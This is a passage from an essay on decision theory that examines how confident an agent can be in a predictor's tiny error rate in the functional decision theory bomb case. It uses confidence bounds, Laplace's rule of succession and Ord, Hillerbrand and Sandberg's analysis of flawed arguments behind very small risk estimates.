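If death is valued at $10 million, FDT recommends Left if the predictor's error rate is below 10⁻⁵, so the rate doesn't have to be as low as 10⁻²⁴. After 300,000 games without an error, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate would be about 10⁻⁵. A billion people who take Left, each playing once a day, would produce that many games in about 26 seconds. For the $1,000 fine, just over 30 games without an error would be enough.

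The probability that FDT uses depends on the agent's beliefs before she saw the record as well as on the record itself, so a 95% bound is not enough to determine it. If she first considered every error rate between zero and one equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of an error in the next game at 1/(n + 2) after n games without an error. About 100,000 such games would bring this down to 10⁻⁵. An agent who strongly suspected at the start that the predictor can't reliably predict Left-takers would need more.

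In the bomb case, a list of games doesn't show which players were Left-takers. A Right-taker whom the predictor mistakes for a Left-taker takes the empty Left box, just as a correctly predicted Left-taker does, so both games look like successes in the record. An error is visible only when a Left-taker burns.

The error rate for Left-takers is the number of deaths divided by the number of games Left-takers played. The list records the deaths but not how many games Left-takers played. If it shows one death in a trillion trillion games, Left-takers might have played half of them or only the fatal one. The agent would need to learn in some other way what the survivors would have done if they had seen a bomb.

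Anyone who claimed a rate of 10⁻²⁴ would more likely have calculated it from the predictor's design. Suppose the predictor runs eight simulations of the agent, each wrong once in 1,000 runs, and predicts Right for a Left-taker only if all eight are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens once in 1,000⁸, or 10²⁴, games. But suppose all eight use the same brain scan, and one scan in a million is so flawed that every simulation made from it is wrong. The error rate is then about one in a million, however many simulations the predictor adds.

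### When the claim itself may be false

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss this weakness in calculations of very small risks. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is the chance of a catastrophe given that the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound. The overall probability is

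P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In one example, a report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The overall probability of a catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that probability comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

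The formula applies to the bomb case, where X is the event that an agent who takes Left finds a live bomb there, and A is the event that the claim about the predictor is sound. Given A, the probability of X is 10⁻²⁴, which is small enough to ignore. The remaining risk is the prior chance that the claim is false and the bomb is in Left regardless of what the agent would do. If avoiding death is worth $10 million to the agent, this chance must again be below about one in 100,000 for FDT to recommend Left.

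With the numbers from Ord and colleagues' example, the chance of a bomb is one in a million. Being a Left-taker then has an expected cost of $10, and FDT still recommends Left. If instead the claimed error rate has a 1% chance of being false, and there is a 1% chance of a bomb if it is, the chance of a bomb is one in 10,000. The expected cost is then $1,000, and FDT recommends Right. A stated rate of one in a billion would not change the advice in either case.

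Neither pair of figures is unreasonable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and they note that a paper can be seriously flawed without being retracted. They also suggest that people make about one mistake in every 1,000 simple calculations, based partly on how often hospitals get drug doses wrong. A Left-taker would have to be very confident in the claim to put her chance of finding a bomb below one in 100,000.

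Ord and colleagues argue that when a claim gives an extremely low probability, doubt about it is more likely to raise the risk than lower it, because practically any alternative is higher. A second argument for the claim can reduce the risk if its flaws are independent of the first one's. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, both are flawed one time in 10,000. With a 1% chance of a bomb when both are flawed, the risk falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million, and FDT again recommends Left.

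The chance of a bomb if the claim is false is much harder to estimate. The commenter who withdrew the two-billion example said that no evidence could establish an error rate of 10⁻²⁴, and that in practice one should take the right-hand box. The commenter wouldn't fully trust that box either, since anyone who had set up such a choice might have put bombs in both. That suspicion affects FDT's advice only if it makes one box more dangerous than the other. If both boxes are equally likely to explode whatever the agent would do, Left-takers and Right-takers face the same extra risk.

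Another participant in the thread under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* asked how the agent could know so much about a long-dead predictor, and said that she should trust the sight of a bomb more than a story about the predictor's accuracy. A calculation supports this. Suppose that, before looking, an agent who knows she is a Left-taker thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the claim of accuracy is false and the bomb is there regardless. If she then sees a bomb, either the claim is false or an accurate predictor has made an error that happens once in a trillion trillion games. The odds are about 10¹⁸ to 1 that the claim is false.

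Because her prior chance was only one in a million, FDT still recommends Left, even though she is now practically certain that the bomb was never connected to her choice.
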